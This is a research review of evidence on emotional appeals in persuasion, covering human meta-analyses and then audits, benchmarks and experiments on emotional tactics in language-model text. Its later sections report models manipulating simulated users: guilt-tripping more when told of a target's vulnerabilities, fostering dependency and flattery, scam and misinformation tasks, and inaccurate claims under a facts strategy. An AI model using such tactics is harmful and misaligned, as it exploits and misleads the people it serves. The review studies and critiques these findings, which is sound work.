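Hornik and Miniero conclude that emotional appeals persuade better than rational ones (r = .31 against .14), but they count only sex, humour and fear as emotional. Fear did slightly worse than comparison with a competitor, which they count as rational. The advantage comes from sex and humour, so it gives no reason to expect guilt, anger or fear to be very persuasive. It also depends on the medium, since emotional appeals were more than twice as effective on television as elsewhere.

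Later papers from the same research programme found the same ranking. *Quantitative evaluation of persuasive appeals using comparative meta-analysis* (Hornik, Ofir and Rachamim, 2016) again placed sex and humour above fear and rational appeals, but reported weaker effects than the earlier literature had. *Advertising appeals, moderators, and impact on persuasion* (2017) found that emotional appeals had larger effects on television and in more recent studies.

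The two columns for persuasion differ most for sexual appeals. A d of 1.04 would mean that a randomly chosen person who saw a sexual advertisement was more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who saw an ordinary one about 77% of the time. O'Keefe and Hoeken's figure implies 51%, which is close to chance. Different comparison groups may explain part of the gap for fear or framing, but both analyses of sexual appeals compare messages with and without the appeal, so the choice of studies probably matters more there. The higher figure comes from 64 studies and the lower from 11. Neither is a safe benchmark, but an average effect of 1.04 is hard to believe for advertisements.

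### Hope, pride, empathy and stories

*Hope Appeals Meta-Analysis* screened 1,303 studies and included 15. Hope appeals had no reliable overall effect on persuasion, but they had a positive effect when compared with non-emotional appeals. They also led people to seek more information. Hope may therefore make a plain message more persuasive without working better than other emotional appeals, though 15 studies are too few to be confident of that.

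There appears to be no meta-analysis of messages that appeal to pride. Researchers have pooled studies of how pride relates to environmentally friendly behaviour, but people can feel proud of recycling without having read a message meant to make them proud.

Empathy appeals also seem to lack a dedicated meta-analysis. The closest evidence is on charity appeals that describe one identifiable victim, such as a named child, instead of an unidentified person or group. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that identifying the victim had an average advantage of r = .052 (d of about 0.10). Stories had a similar advantage over non-narrative messages (d = 0.13). Peng and colleagues found a larger average effect for guilt appeals that told a story (0.32) than for those that did not (0.15), but the difference disappeared once they controlled for other features of the studies.

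The wording of a message can also change how people feel without changing how persuasive it is. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* pooled 25 studies and found that describing gains produces positive emotions (d = 0.31), while describing losses produces negative ones (d = 0.22). Yet O'Keefe and Hoeken found almost no average difference in persuasion between gain and loss messages across 165 effects and more than 50,000 people. One possible explanation is that each kind of emotion makes the message that produces it more persuasive, so neither wording has an overall advantage.

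### Thirty message choices compared

O'Keefe and Hoeken's review is the best available check on whether any of these averages can guide a writer. They searched for meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message, such as a funny one and a serious one. When several meta-analyses covered the same choice, they used the one with the most effect sizes. They recalculated every average by the same method and added a prediction interval to each. The review covered 30 message choices and 280,591 participants.

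The median of the 30 average effects was r = .10, a d of about 0.20. The averages ranged from almost zero to .287, and 22 of them differed reliably from zero. So the choices do make a difference, but usually a small one. These figures may be too high, since studies with disappointing results are less likely to be included in a meta-analysis. The studies were also small, with a median of 161 participants, whereas reliably detecting an r of .10 takes about 780.

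The prediction intervals were very wide. A typical one ran from about −.16 to .37 (−0.32 to 0.80 in d). In 28 of the 30 cases the interval included zero, so the version that is better on average could turn out worse in a new study. Those 28 cases included humour, sexual content, stories, identifiable victims and stronger threats.

The two exceptions are the amount of evidence in a message and disrupt-then-reframe, a sales technique in which the seller confuses people with an odd phrase and then restates the offer. Neither is an emotional appeal. Messages with more evidence had an average advantage of 0.46, with a prediction interval from 0.08 to 0.86. On these data, adding evidence is a safer way to improve a message than adding a joke or a threat.

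O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether an appeal's effect can be predicted from moderators, the conditions under which it works better or worse. Humour, for instance, might fail in general but work on uninvolved audiences. They examined 93 averages under one condition and 214 under combinations of two. Of these 307 prediction intervals, 301 still included zero.

They also looked at the most favourable cases by taking, for each message choice with enough data, the single condition with the largest average effect. This typically raised r by only .06, and 13 of the 15 intervals still included zero. When they instead picked the conditions with the most consistent effects, the averages were smaller than before, so writers could rarely get an effect that was both somewhat larger and somewhat more predictable.

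A real moderator can explain little of the variation in an appeal's effects. Suppose the true effects average 0.20, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.25, and that half the studies average 0.30 and the other half 0.10. The average is three times as large in the first half, but the split explains only 0.1², or 0.01, of a total variance of 0.0625. Within each half, τ is still √0.0525, or about 0.23. Even in the first half, most true effects would lie between −0.16 and 0.76, and about one in ten would be negative.

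The guilt data show the same pattern. On average, guilt appeals without blame had more than four times the effect of those with blame, but this difference explains only about 3% of the variation that Peng and colleagues measured. Avoiding blame makes a guilt appeal more likely to work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The 214 averages for combinations of conditions cover only nine of the 30 message choices, because the others had too few studies. Two of the nine, one-sided versus two-sided messages and identifiable victims, supplied 135 of the averages. O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that subtler moderators, or combinations of more than two, might still make effects dependable, but nobody has yet shown which ones would.

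### Why one number per emotion is not enough

Suppose a language model writes a guilt appeal for an ambulance service, and it beats a neutral letter by d = 0.50. Human guilt appeals average 0.19, but if their true effects vary as much as Peng and colleagues' data imply, roughly a quarter of them are larger than 0.50. The result would therefore show that the model wrote a good letter, but not that it writes better guilt appeals than people do. To test that, an experimenter would have to send some residents the model's letter and others a guilt letter by an experienced fundraiser, then compare the donations.

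The human averages are still useful for planning experiments and judging whether a result is plausible. They suggest that experimenters who replace a plain message with an emotional one should expect a difference of about 0.2 and recruit enough people to detect it. A reported effect of 1.0 would be a reason to check the control group and the outcome measure before crediting the person or model that wrote the message.

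The table gives the main human figures, converted to d where necessary. The last column lists negative averages and prediction intervals that extend below zero. Most of these would be backfires only in the weaker sense that the appeal does worse than a less emotional message.

| Appeal | Studies or effects | Comparison group | Average d | Sign of backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 248, Tannenbaum and colleagues | No message, neutral message or milder appeal | 0.29 | No category reliably negative |
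| Stronger threat | 48, O'Keefe and Hoeken | Weaker threat | 0.20 | Prediction interval −0.86 to 1.32 |
| Guilt message | 26, Peng and colleagues | Neutral control | 0.19 | −0.20 without a remedy, from three studies |
| Guilt after a transgression | 47, Boster and colleagues | People not made to feel guilty | 0.54 | None reported |
| Anger, effect on attitudes | 36, Walter and colleagues | Neutral equivalent | −0.06 | −0.18 for ambient anger |
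| Anger, effect on intentions | 17, Walter and colleagues | Neutral equivalent | 0.12 | None reliable |
| Anger, effect on behaviour | 13, mostly negotiations, Walter and colleagues | Neutral equivalent | 0.30 | None reliable |
| Humour | 58, O'Keefe and Hoeken | Non-humorous message | 0.24 | Prediction interval −0.63 to 1.15 |
| Sexual content | 11, O'Keefe and Hoeken | Non-sexual message | 0.04 | Prediction interval −0.61 to 0.70 |
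| Hope | 15, *Hope Appeals Meta-Analysis* | Varied | No reliable overall effect | None reported |
| Identifiable victim | 41, O'Keefe and Hoeken | Non-identifiable victim | 0.10 | Prediction interval −0.35 to 0.57 |
| Story | 34, O'Keefe and Hoeken | Non-narrative message | 0.13 | Prediction interval −0.22 to 0.49 |

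## Audits of model text: which emotional tactics appear

In everyday conversations, language models mostly explain and encourage. They use negative emotions less than people do, but they use guilt and other emotional pressure more when the task rewards it. This evidence comes from audits, which count how often tactics appear in text but don't measure whether they persuade anyone.

### How an audit works

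An audit needs a list of defined tactics, a sample of model text, annotators who mark the tactics they find, and a measure of how much the annotators agree. For example, to learn how often models use guilt in fundraising, an auditor could ask several models for 100 letters each on behalf of an ambulance service. Two people would read every letter separately and mark any that fit the definition of a guilt appeal. When there are thousands of texts, auditors usually have a language model label them, and the auditors check a sample of its labels against human ones.

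Percentage agreement is misleading for rare tactics. Suppose each annotator finds guilt in 10 of 100 letters, but only 5 of those letters are the same. They still agree on 90 letters, because neither finds guilt in 85 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, chance alone would produce agreement on 82% of the letters, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

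### Everyday conversations

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited what models write when nobody has asked them to persuade. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A simulated user asked the question and followed up in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. They ran every combination of question and style on five models, with and without an instruction to be persuasive, which gave 6,000 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40.

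The table compares model replies with 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts. Some of its figures come from adding or subtracting published differences.

| Technique | Model replies | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 40 | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| Reflective thinking (prompting people to think it through themselves) | 21.3% | 2.7% |
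| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because one worked example in the annotation instructions labels an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as a logical appeal, and by that standard almost any helpful answer counts as persuasion.

Negative emotion appeals were 10.3 percentage points more common in the human comments than in the models' responses, and personal testimony was 7.8 points more common. Threats appeared only in the human comments. The comparison is uneven because the commenters were answering a whole post in public, while the models were answering one question in private. Upvotes may also favour emotional comments. Even so, the results give little reason to think that models frighten or shame people in everyday conversations more than other people do.

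The tactics varied widely by topic. Logical appeals were much less common in replies about mental health than on the other three topics, where they appeared in 76% to 82% of replies. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of mental health replies, and compliments, affirmation and appeals to positive emotion were also more common there. Poungpeth and colleagues consider this shift arguably appropriate, but they warn that constant affirmation might validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help, though their audit can't show whether it does. The user's style mattered less, though compliments were 16.4 points more common when users shared anecdotes.

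The models also differed. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion 11.1 points more often than the average across models, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 used more logical appeals (9.2 points above average) and more evidence (8.0 points above). Someone who asks Qwen3 for support will therefore probably get more emotional validation than someone who asks Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 used framing more than average (by 8.3 points), and Gemini 2.5 Flash used reciprocity more (by 7.5 points). Qwen3's mix of techniques was closest to the human one, and Gemini's was furthest from it.

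These smaller differences are less certain than the gap between models and people. Two experts labelled 53 model replies and, after discussing their disagreements, reached a kappa of .847 when all decisions counted equally, but only .597 when all techniques counted equally, so they probably agreed less about the rarer techniques. Gemini's labels were less reliable still, with only about 58% matching a label from either expert. The limit of three labels per reply could also hide emotional appeals, because a long answer with three explanations and one frightening sentence might count as purely logical.

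### What changes when the goal is to persuade

Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren found in 2018 that people use more emotional language when they try to persuade (summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*). In one experiment, 1,285 people wrote a five-star review of an Amazon product. Some had to persuade readers to buy it, while others only had to describe its good points. The reviews were equally positive, but those meant to persuade used more emotional words, such as "thrilling" instead of "excellent". Writers still did this when they had to remember an eight-digit number, which left them little capacity for strategy, and when they were writing for "rational" readers, whom emotional language might put off.

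The models in the Reddit audit changed differently when Poungpeth and colleagues told them to be persuasive. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies, and framing rose by 18.4 points. Reflective thinking, which helps users reach their own conclusions, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. Every model except Qwen3 changed its use of at least one technique by more than 20 points.

This result may be partly due to the instruction, which described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and called for clarity and coherence. That wording encourages explanation, and a prompt that cast the model as a fundraiser might have produced more emotion. The two studies also measured different things, since Rocklage and colleagues scored the emotionality of individual words and Poungpeth and colleagues labelled the main techniques in a reply.

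An earlier comparison also found little sign that models rely on emotion. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) analysed arguments by Claude 3 Opus and by people on 56 policy claims. Their average sentiment scores were almost the same (1.00 and 0.98). The model's arguments used more moral language (12.09 against 9.91) and were harder to read.

The sentiment result is weaker than it looks. The score adds up positive words and subtracts negative ones, so an argument full of both fear and hope could score as neutral. Carrasco-Farré also seems to have counted each argument three times, once for each person who read it. The 56 claims and four prompts would give 224 model arguments, but the analysis includes 672, and every word count it reports is a multiple of three. The difference in moral language is large enough to remain after correcting for this.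 The correction would make the sentiment estimate less precise, so the true difference could be larger than the published interval suggests.

### Asking for emotion directly

Models write more emotionally when asked to. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) had 12 models argue about controversial issues such as abortion and the death penalty. They prompted the models for emotional arguments, for rational arguments and, as a baseline, just for arguments to change someone's mind. They then used software to count the words in each response in categories such as anxiety, anger and insight.

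The emotional prompt produced the most emotional language, including the most words about anxiety and sadness. The tone was more positive than negative in every model except Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Words for specific negative emotions were rare. Anxiety words, for example, made up at most 0.46% of a model's text on average. Anger, however, was more common under the rational prompt than the emotional one, and in most models it was highest at baseline. A plain request to change someone's mind can therefore produce an angry argument, though the topics may account for some of the anger.

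Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues also report that emotional prompts produced more of the words they treat as signs of rational persuasion, which they call a paradox. These include words about insight and certainty, which can appear in any personal plea. For example, "You know in your heart that this is wrong" uses the word "know" but gives no reason. This result more likely means that word counts measure reasoning poorly than that emotional prompts improve it. The comparison with the baseline has another problem, because only the emotional and rational prompts described the reader's gender and personality.

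Four researchers also read 517 of the responses and looked for six principles of influence popularised by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They counted a principle as present if at least three of them found it. Social proof, which points to what other people do or believe, appeared in 59% of responses and authority in 45.6%. Under the emotional prompt, models used more liking and sympathy, social proof, scarcity, and commitment and consistency, which presses people to act in line with what they have already said or done. The rational prompt, which asked for "rational arguments", changed the amount of emotion and also led models to rely mainly on authority and social proof.

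Models are better at making text more emotional than at producing a particular emotion. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), researchers told models to make arguments more emotional with devices such as imagery and vivid language. Human raters found the results more emotional than the originals in 30 of 32 combinations of model and device. But the emotion in the text matched the intended one in only 20.7% of cases for GPT-4o mini and 50.4% for the best model. Experimenters who ask a model for a guilt appeal therefore need to check that it wrote one before testing the text on readers.

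The genre also affects which tactics appear. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) compared propaganda articles written by people with ones written by three models. GPT-4o used flag-waving, an appeal to patriotic feeling, about three times as often as the human writers. Llama 3.1 used name-calling about a third as often as the human writers, and Mistral Small 3 about half as often.

### Persuasion that annotators miss

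In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) studied style and detection instead of emotional tactics. They built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 texts generated by four models in six languages. The models paraphrased human-written persuasive texts, rewrote them to be subtler or more intense, or wrote new ones from a one-sentence summary.

In English, the model texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human originals, repeated fewer words and used fewer function words such as articles and pronouns. Versions meant to be more intense contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "worst". Subtler versions contained more plain statements and used "might" more often. Modzelewski and colleagues acknowledge that many of these features may distinguish model writing from human writing in general.

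The detection results matter more for audits because most auditors use models as annotators. Modzelewski and colleagues asked four models to tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On texts based on news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 for human persuasion, 0.90 for texts that models wrote from a summary and 0.40 for subtle rewrites of the human texts. Averaged over detectors and English datasets, scores for subtle rewrites were about 20% lower than for the human originals.

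Although the subtle versions may have been less persuasive, most probably still contained some persuasion, because trained annotators found that nearly 98% of the 400 English texts they checked met the criteria for it. An audit that relies on a model to find appeals to guilt or fear is therefore likely to undercount the well-disguised ones.

### Benchmarks that count manipulation

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to draw out six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own interests. User retention, the pattern closest to an emotional tactic, occurs when a chatbot fosters a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. Three annotator models detected it in 77% of responses to the relevant prompts, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The average across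 all six patterns was 48%.

The prompts were adversarial, so the 77% isn't a rate for ordinary conversations. A user who asks a chatbot to be a friend will get more friendly replies than one who wants help with a spreadsheet. The 14 models are also old now, and Kran and colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than companion apps, where a chatbot may appeal to attachment by trying to make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye.

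*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with PersuSafety, a benchmark in which a model talks to a simulated target in pursuit of a goal, such as spreading misinformation or running a financial scam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversations for 15 unethical strategies, rating each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and human checkers found 92.6% of its assessments accurate. For most models, deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common strategies.

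The most worrying result is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B used more emotional manipulation when Liu and colleagues told them about the target's vulnerabilities, even though the 100 tasks had ethically neutral goals. Claude's average score rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping. Llama's score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07. A model judge assigned the scores and the target was simulated, but the comparison is informative because each model faced the same tasks with and without the information.

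Comparisons between the models are less reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used unethical strategies heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a gap in its safety training. But they scored only the tasks that a model accepted, so each model's average covers a different set of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged its own conversations.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model advised a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, such as a consumer choice or a personal crisis, and GPT-4o scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10. Flattering feedback averaged above 3 and encouraging dependency between 2 and 3, while emotional blackmail and false urgency averaged below 1. Like the models in the Reddit audit, these produced more warmth than threat, but *CogManip* counts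 the warmth as manipulation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest total scores, all above 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite its similar general ability. Every model had a hidden objective, so the scores don't show what the models do unprompted. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put the user's autonomy first, its dependency score fell by 1.41 and its emotional blackmail score by 1.03. The two scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36 when they told it to push users towards a particular outcome or keep them talking. Neither set of instructions made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

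### Why counts don't carry over

Audits can disagree about the same text because they define tactics differently. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as one that stimulates "excessive" negative emotions, so an annotator has to decide how much fear the facts justify. The Reddit audit uses a broader category, negative emotion appeals, which could include a truthful warning about a slow ambulance that the narrower definition might not. Results also depend on the instructions given to the model. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses when they told the model to use them and in 8.8% when they did not.

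A model's ranking also depends on the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in five settings, including bargaining, sales and debate. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. The study measured behaviors such as lying and exploitation, not emotional appeals, but it is a reason to doubt that one audit can identify the most manipulative model in general.

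A model that rarely manipulates in a test may be unwilling rather than unable to do so. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares 15 models on nine published tests of persuasion. The eight reliable tests ranked the models quite differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation, largely because it declined to take part. In a test that asked for arguments in support of false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

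The readers in these benchmarks were language models too, and a simulated user can't feel guilty or stop trusting a charity. In *CogManip*, emotional blackmail was rare but had the strongest negative correlation with users' resistance (−.81), while flattering feedback was common and had a much weaker one (−.33). Because GPT-4o both played the user and scored the conversations, this isn't good evidence that the rarer tactic works better. The correlation may reflect only an association GPT-4o learned between emotional blackmail and giving in.

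## Experiments that vary the emotional content of model output

To test whether emotion makes a model more persuasive, an experimenter should keep the model and the request the same, vary how emotional the text is, and randomly assign readers to versions. Correlations between individual cues and outcomes, such as those in Google DeepMind's study, can't separate the effect of a cue from the effects of everything else in the conversation. The experiments closest to this design suggest that facts change opinions more than emotional strategies do, though emotional strategies may be slightly better at getting people to act.

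### Stories, moral values and facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

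The model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven each described a strategy. The table gives the effect of each strategy in points on the 0 to 100 scale, averaged over the three experiments. The last column gives the number of checkable factual claims that models made per conversation in the third experiment.

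| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Against the plain instruction | Against information | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | – | 21.8 |
| Combined | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | −0.92 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical devices from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | −1.03 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | +0.04 | −2.25 | 12.0 |
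| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | – | −2.29 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | −2.31 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | −3.07 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing | −1.53 | −3.82 | 2.4 |

Storytelling, moral reframing and deep canvassing are the strategies closest to emotional appeals. To argue for a tax to fund the ambulance service, a model using storytelling might describe a family waiting for help. A model using moral reframing might tell a resident who values loyalty that neighbours look after their own, and one using deep canvassing would first ask whether the resident has ever had to call an ambulance. None of these strategies improved on the plain instruction, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did reliably worse.

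This is indirect evidence about emotional appeals, because none of the strategies included an instruction to arouse fear, guilt or any other particular feeling. Stories and moral arguments do not always stir emotion. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share, and participants had read a consent form that mentioned AI, so they may have discounted its stories more than they would a neighbour's.

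The differences between strategies are also small. Every strategy persuaded people. The plain instruction raised agreement by 8.34 points over the control group, and deep canvassing raised it by roughly 6.8. If the standard deviation of the answers was about 25 points, deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction by a d of 0.06, and information did better by 0.09. The difference of zero for stories told by a model is compatible with the small and variable advantage that O'Keefe and Hoeken found for stories written by people. It may also understate the effect of stories, because a model given the plain instruction could also tell one.

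Results for storytelling ranged from −0.80 to +0.75 points across the study and never differed reliably from zero. The gap between information and deep canvassing varied more, from about three points in the first two experiments to over six in the third, which used only commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

### What the facts contributed

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of the information strategy to the number of claims the models made. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = .87). Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, with a correlation of .77, though the interval ran from .09 to .99. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points.

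The number of claims does not explain why the more emotional strategies did badly. In the third experiment, models that used deep canvassing made about two fewer claims per conversation than models with the plain instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for only 0.6 of the 3.5 points by which they did worse. The 0.30 is only an association, because the experiment randomized the strategy but not the number of claims. Storytelling produced more claims than the plain instruction and still had no advantage. Perhaps models using these strategies listen or tell stories in turns they could have used to make their case.

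The information strategy made models less accurate. With it, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Grok-3's average accuracy score fell from 69 to 46 out of 100. But false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

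The difference between the information strategy and the emotional ones is therefore not the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation. GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation under the information strategy, roughly ten of which would have been inaccurate. Few people can check that many claims in nine minutes, and rational persuasion requires that people be able to examine the reasons they are given and reject them. A true story about one slow ambulance, though emotional, might leave a resident better informed than those claims would.

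### From opinions to signatures

An emotional appeal might get people to act without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) measured both opinions and actions. Two of the strategies it tested were designed to appeal to emotion. In "emotional activation", the model tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid imagery, asking people to take someone else's perspective, and presenting the issue as an injustice. In "anticipated regret", the model asked people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act, which resembles a guilt appeal but concerns guilt they might feel later.

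In a March 2026 experiment, 9,950 UK adults each talked with GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 2,000 of them were in a control group and talked about a neutral subject such as recycling. The rest were split into eight strategy groups of about 1,000 people each, in which the model tried to get people to sign a real petition, for example on child poverty or the treatment of pigs, without revealing this aim. A signature counted only if the person opened a separate website and entered a name and an email address.

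All eight strategies worked. On average, they raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The table gives the separate results.

| Strategy | Rise in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Combination of all the others | 23.7 |
| Plans for when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| A series of increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation, anticipated regret, appeals to the person's identity, and evidence that individual actions matter | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
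| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The overall average implies that the four strategies in the fourth row averaged about 19 points. The two emotional strategies therefore probably produced more signatures than facts about the issue did, perhaps by two or three points. But with about 1,000 people per group, the difference between any two strategies has a margin of error of around four points. Practical planning, which doesn't appeal to feeling, did at least as well as either emotional strategy.

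The models probably did arouse emotion, even though the emotional strategies performed weakly. After the conversation, people rated how strongly they had experienced the intended effect of each strategy, and the ratings were generally highest for the strategy they had been given. Fear appeals written by people similarly frighten readers much more than they persuade them.

Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition, while some other strategies had no reliable effect on support. Across the eight strategies, the effect on support was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (r = .18). Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but an earlier experiment with 8,000 people and 15 combinations of model and instruction also found almost no relationship (r = .05).

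Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but they raised signing mainly among those who did. Many residents may already think well of the ambulance service but have never given it money. More facts would do little for them, while an appeal to regret might be enough to get them to donate. Facts might help more with residents who doubt that the town needs the service.

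These results may not carry over to ordinary life, because participants were paid and signing a petition takes very little effort. The experiment also can't separate the effects of empathy and outrage, because emotional activation combined them.

### Fear and urgency

No large trial appears to have randomly assigned people to model-written messages built on a single emotion such as fear, guilt, hope or anger. A small experiment by Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, comes closest to testing fear. They recruited 120 people through academic mailing lists and online professional communities and gave each person 12 tasks with replies from a language model. Some replies were neutral. Others used "emotional urgency", a mixture of fear, scarcity and time pressure, or appealed to authority, to what most people do, or to the common good. Each person saw several kinds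 of reply, and the order varied between people.

The outcome was an index of "behavioral vulnerability" from 0 to 1. Emotional urgency scored 0.53, below appeals to authority (0.58) but above social proof (0.49), appeals to the common good (0.46) and neutral replies (0.22). Scores also rose as the replies became more manipulative.

The gap between 0.53 and 0.22 is weak evidence that fear persuades, because the index combines compliance with how well people's trust was calibrated and how emotionally they reacted. A resident who is upset by a frightening reply and refuses to donate could therefore score as more vulnerable than one who calmly refuses. Results for compliance alone would be much more useful.

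The statistics are also inconsistent. Asif and colleagues give the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and the index as .71 in one place and .90 in another. They report that the type of reply explained 41% of the relevant variation (partial η²), but their test statistic, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies about 19%. They also report that the effect of emotional urgency lasted a week, with a persistence score of 0.57. Neutral replies scored 0.32 on the same measure, even though they contained no manipulation whose effect could persist.

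### The same argument with more or less emotion

Experiments that compare persuasion strategies vary much more than emotion. For example, a story and a list of statistics also differ in content, length and number of claims. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tried to isolate emotion by having GPT-4o rewrite an argument to be more or less emotional while keeping its meaning.

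Chen and Eger started with pairs of arguments that took the same side on the same topic, one emotional and one not. For an ambulance tax, the emotional argument might describe a father collapsing at dinner and the other give average response times. A reader chose the more convincing argument, then compared the pair again after GPT-4o had removed the emotion from the first. Emotion helped if the reader switched from the father's story to the response times, and hurt if the toned-down story did better than the original. Chen and Eger also had GPT-4o add emotion to the unemotional argument, and tested a pair in which it had rewritten both arguments.

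They did this for 250 pairs in English and German, from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a collection of arguments written for research. Five people judged each pair. Other raters checked a sample of the rewrites and rated their similarity in content at 4.5 out of 5 on average, so GPT-4o had mostly kept the substance.

In more than half of cases, changing the emotion did not change which argument people found more convincing. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt. It was most likely to help in arguments from political debates. Its effects in German and English were similar when the topics and types of text matched.

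The method can miss small effects. If a reader strongly prefers the father's story, a slightly less moving version will still win, and the result counts as no change. The finding that emotion helped more often than it hurt may also be partly an artefact. When a reader prefers the emotional original, the toned-down version can only do as well or worse, so any recorded change must favour emotion. If most readers started out preferring the emotional argument, random inconsistency in their choices would look like a benefit of emotion. Chen and Eger also treated emotion as a single quantity, so an argument that aroused hope counted the same as one that aroused anger.

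### Emotion and bad arguments

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* used a similar method to study whether emotion hides bad reasoning. The researchers took short arguments that contained a common fallacy, such as attacking the person or treating popularity as proof. One argument claimed that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence about the joy of watching ferrets play, which did not fix the reasoning. The paper also found that models often miss the emotion they aim for.

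The human study used 200 original arguments and 800 emotional versions of them. The models had used techniques such as imagery and loaded words to add anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. Participants judged whether each argument was fallacious, identified the type of fallacy and rated how convincing it was.

People were 5.5% less accurate at telling whether an argument was fallacious when they read the emotional version, and their F1 score for naming the fallacy fell by 14.5%. Both drops are relative, so an accuracy of 70% on the original arguments would fall to about 66% on the emotional ones. Yet people found the emotional versions only slightly more convincing.

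People were worse at detecting fallacies when they perceived fear or sadness in an argument than when they perceived no emotion, and better with enjoyment than with fear or sadness. They also found arguments more convincing when they perceived any of these three emotions. These are correlations, because the researchers could assign the emotion a model aimed for but not the one a reader perceived. Someone who already finds an argument convincing may be more likely to see something frightening in it.

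Two other factors could explain part of the drop in detection. Imagery and storytelling add a sentence, and a longer argument may be harder to analyse even if the extra sentence is unemotional. A version with an added neutral sentence would test this. An earlier check also found that the models preserved the original fallacy in only 89% of their rewrites, so participants who didn't find it may sometimes have been right.

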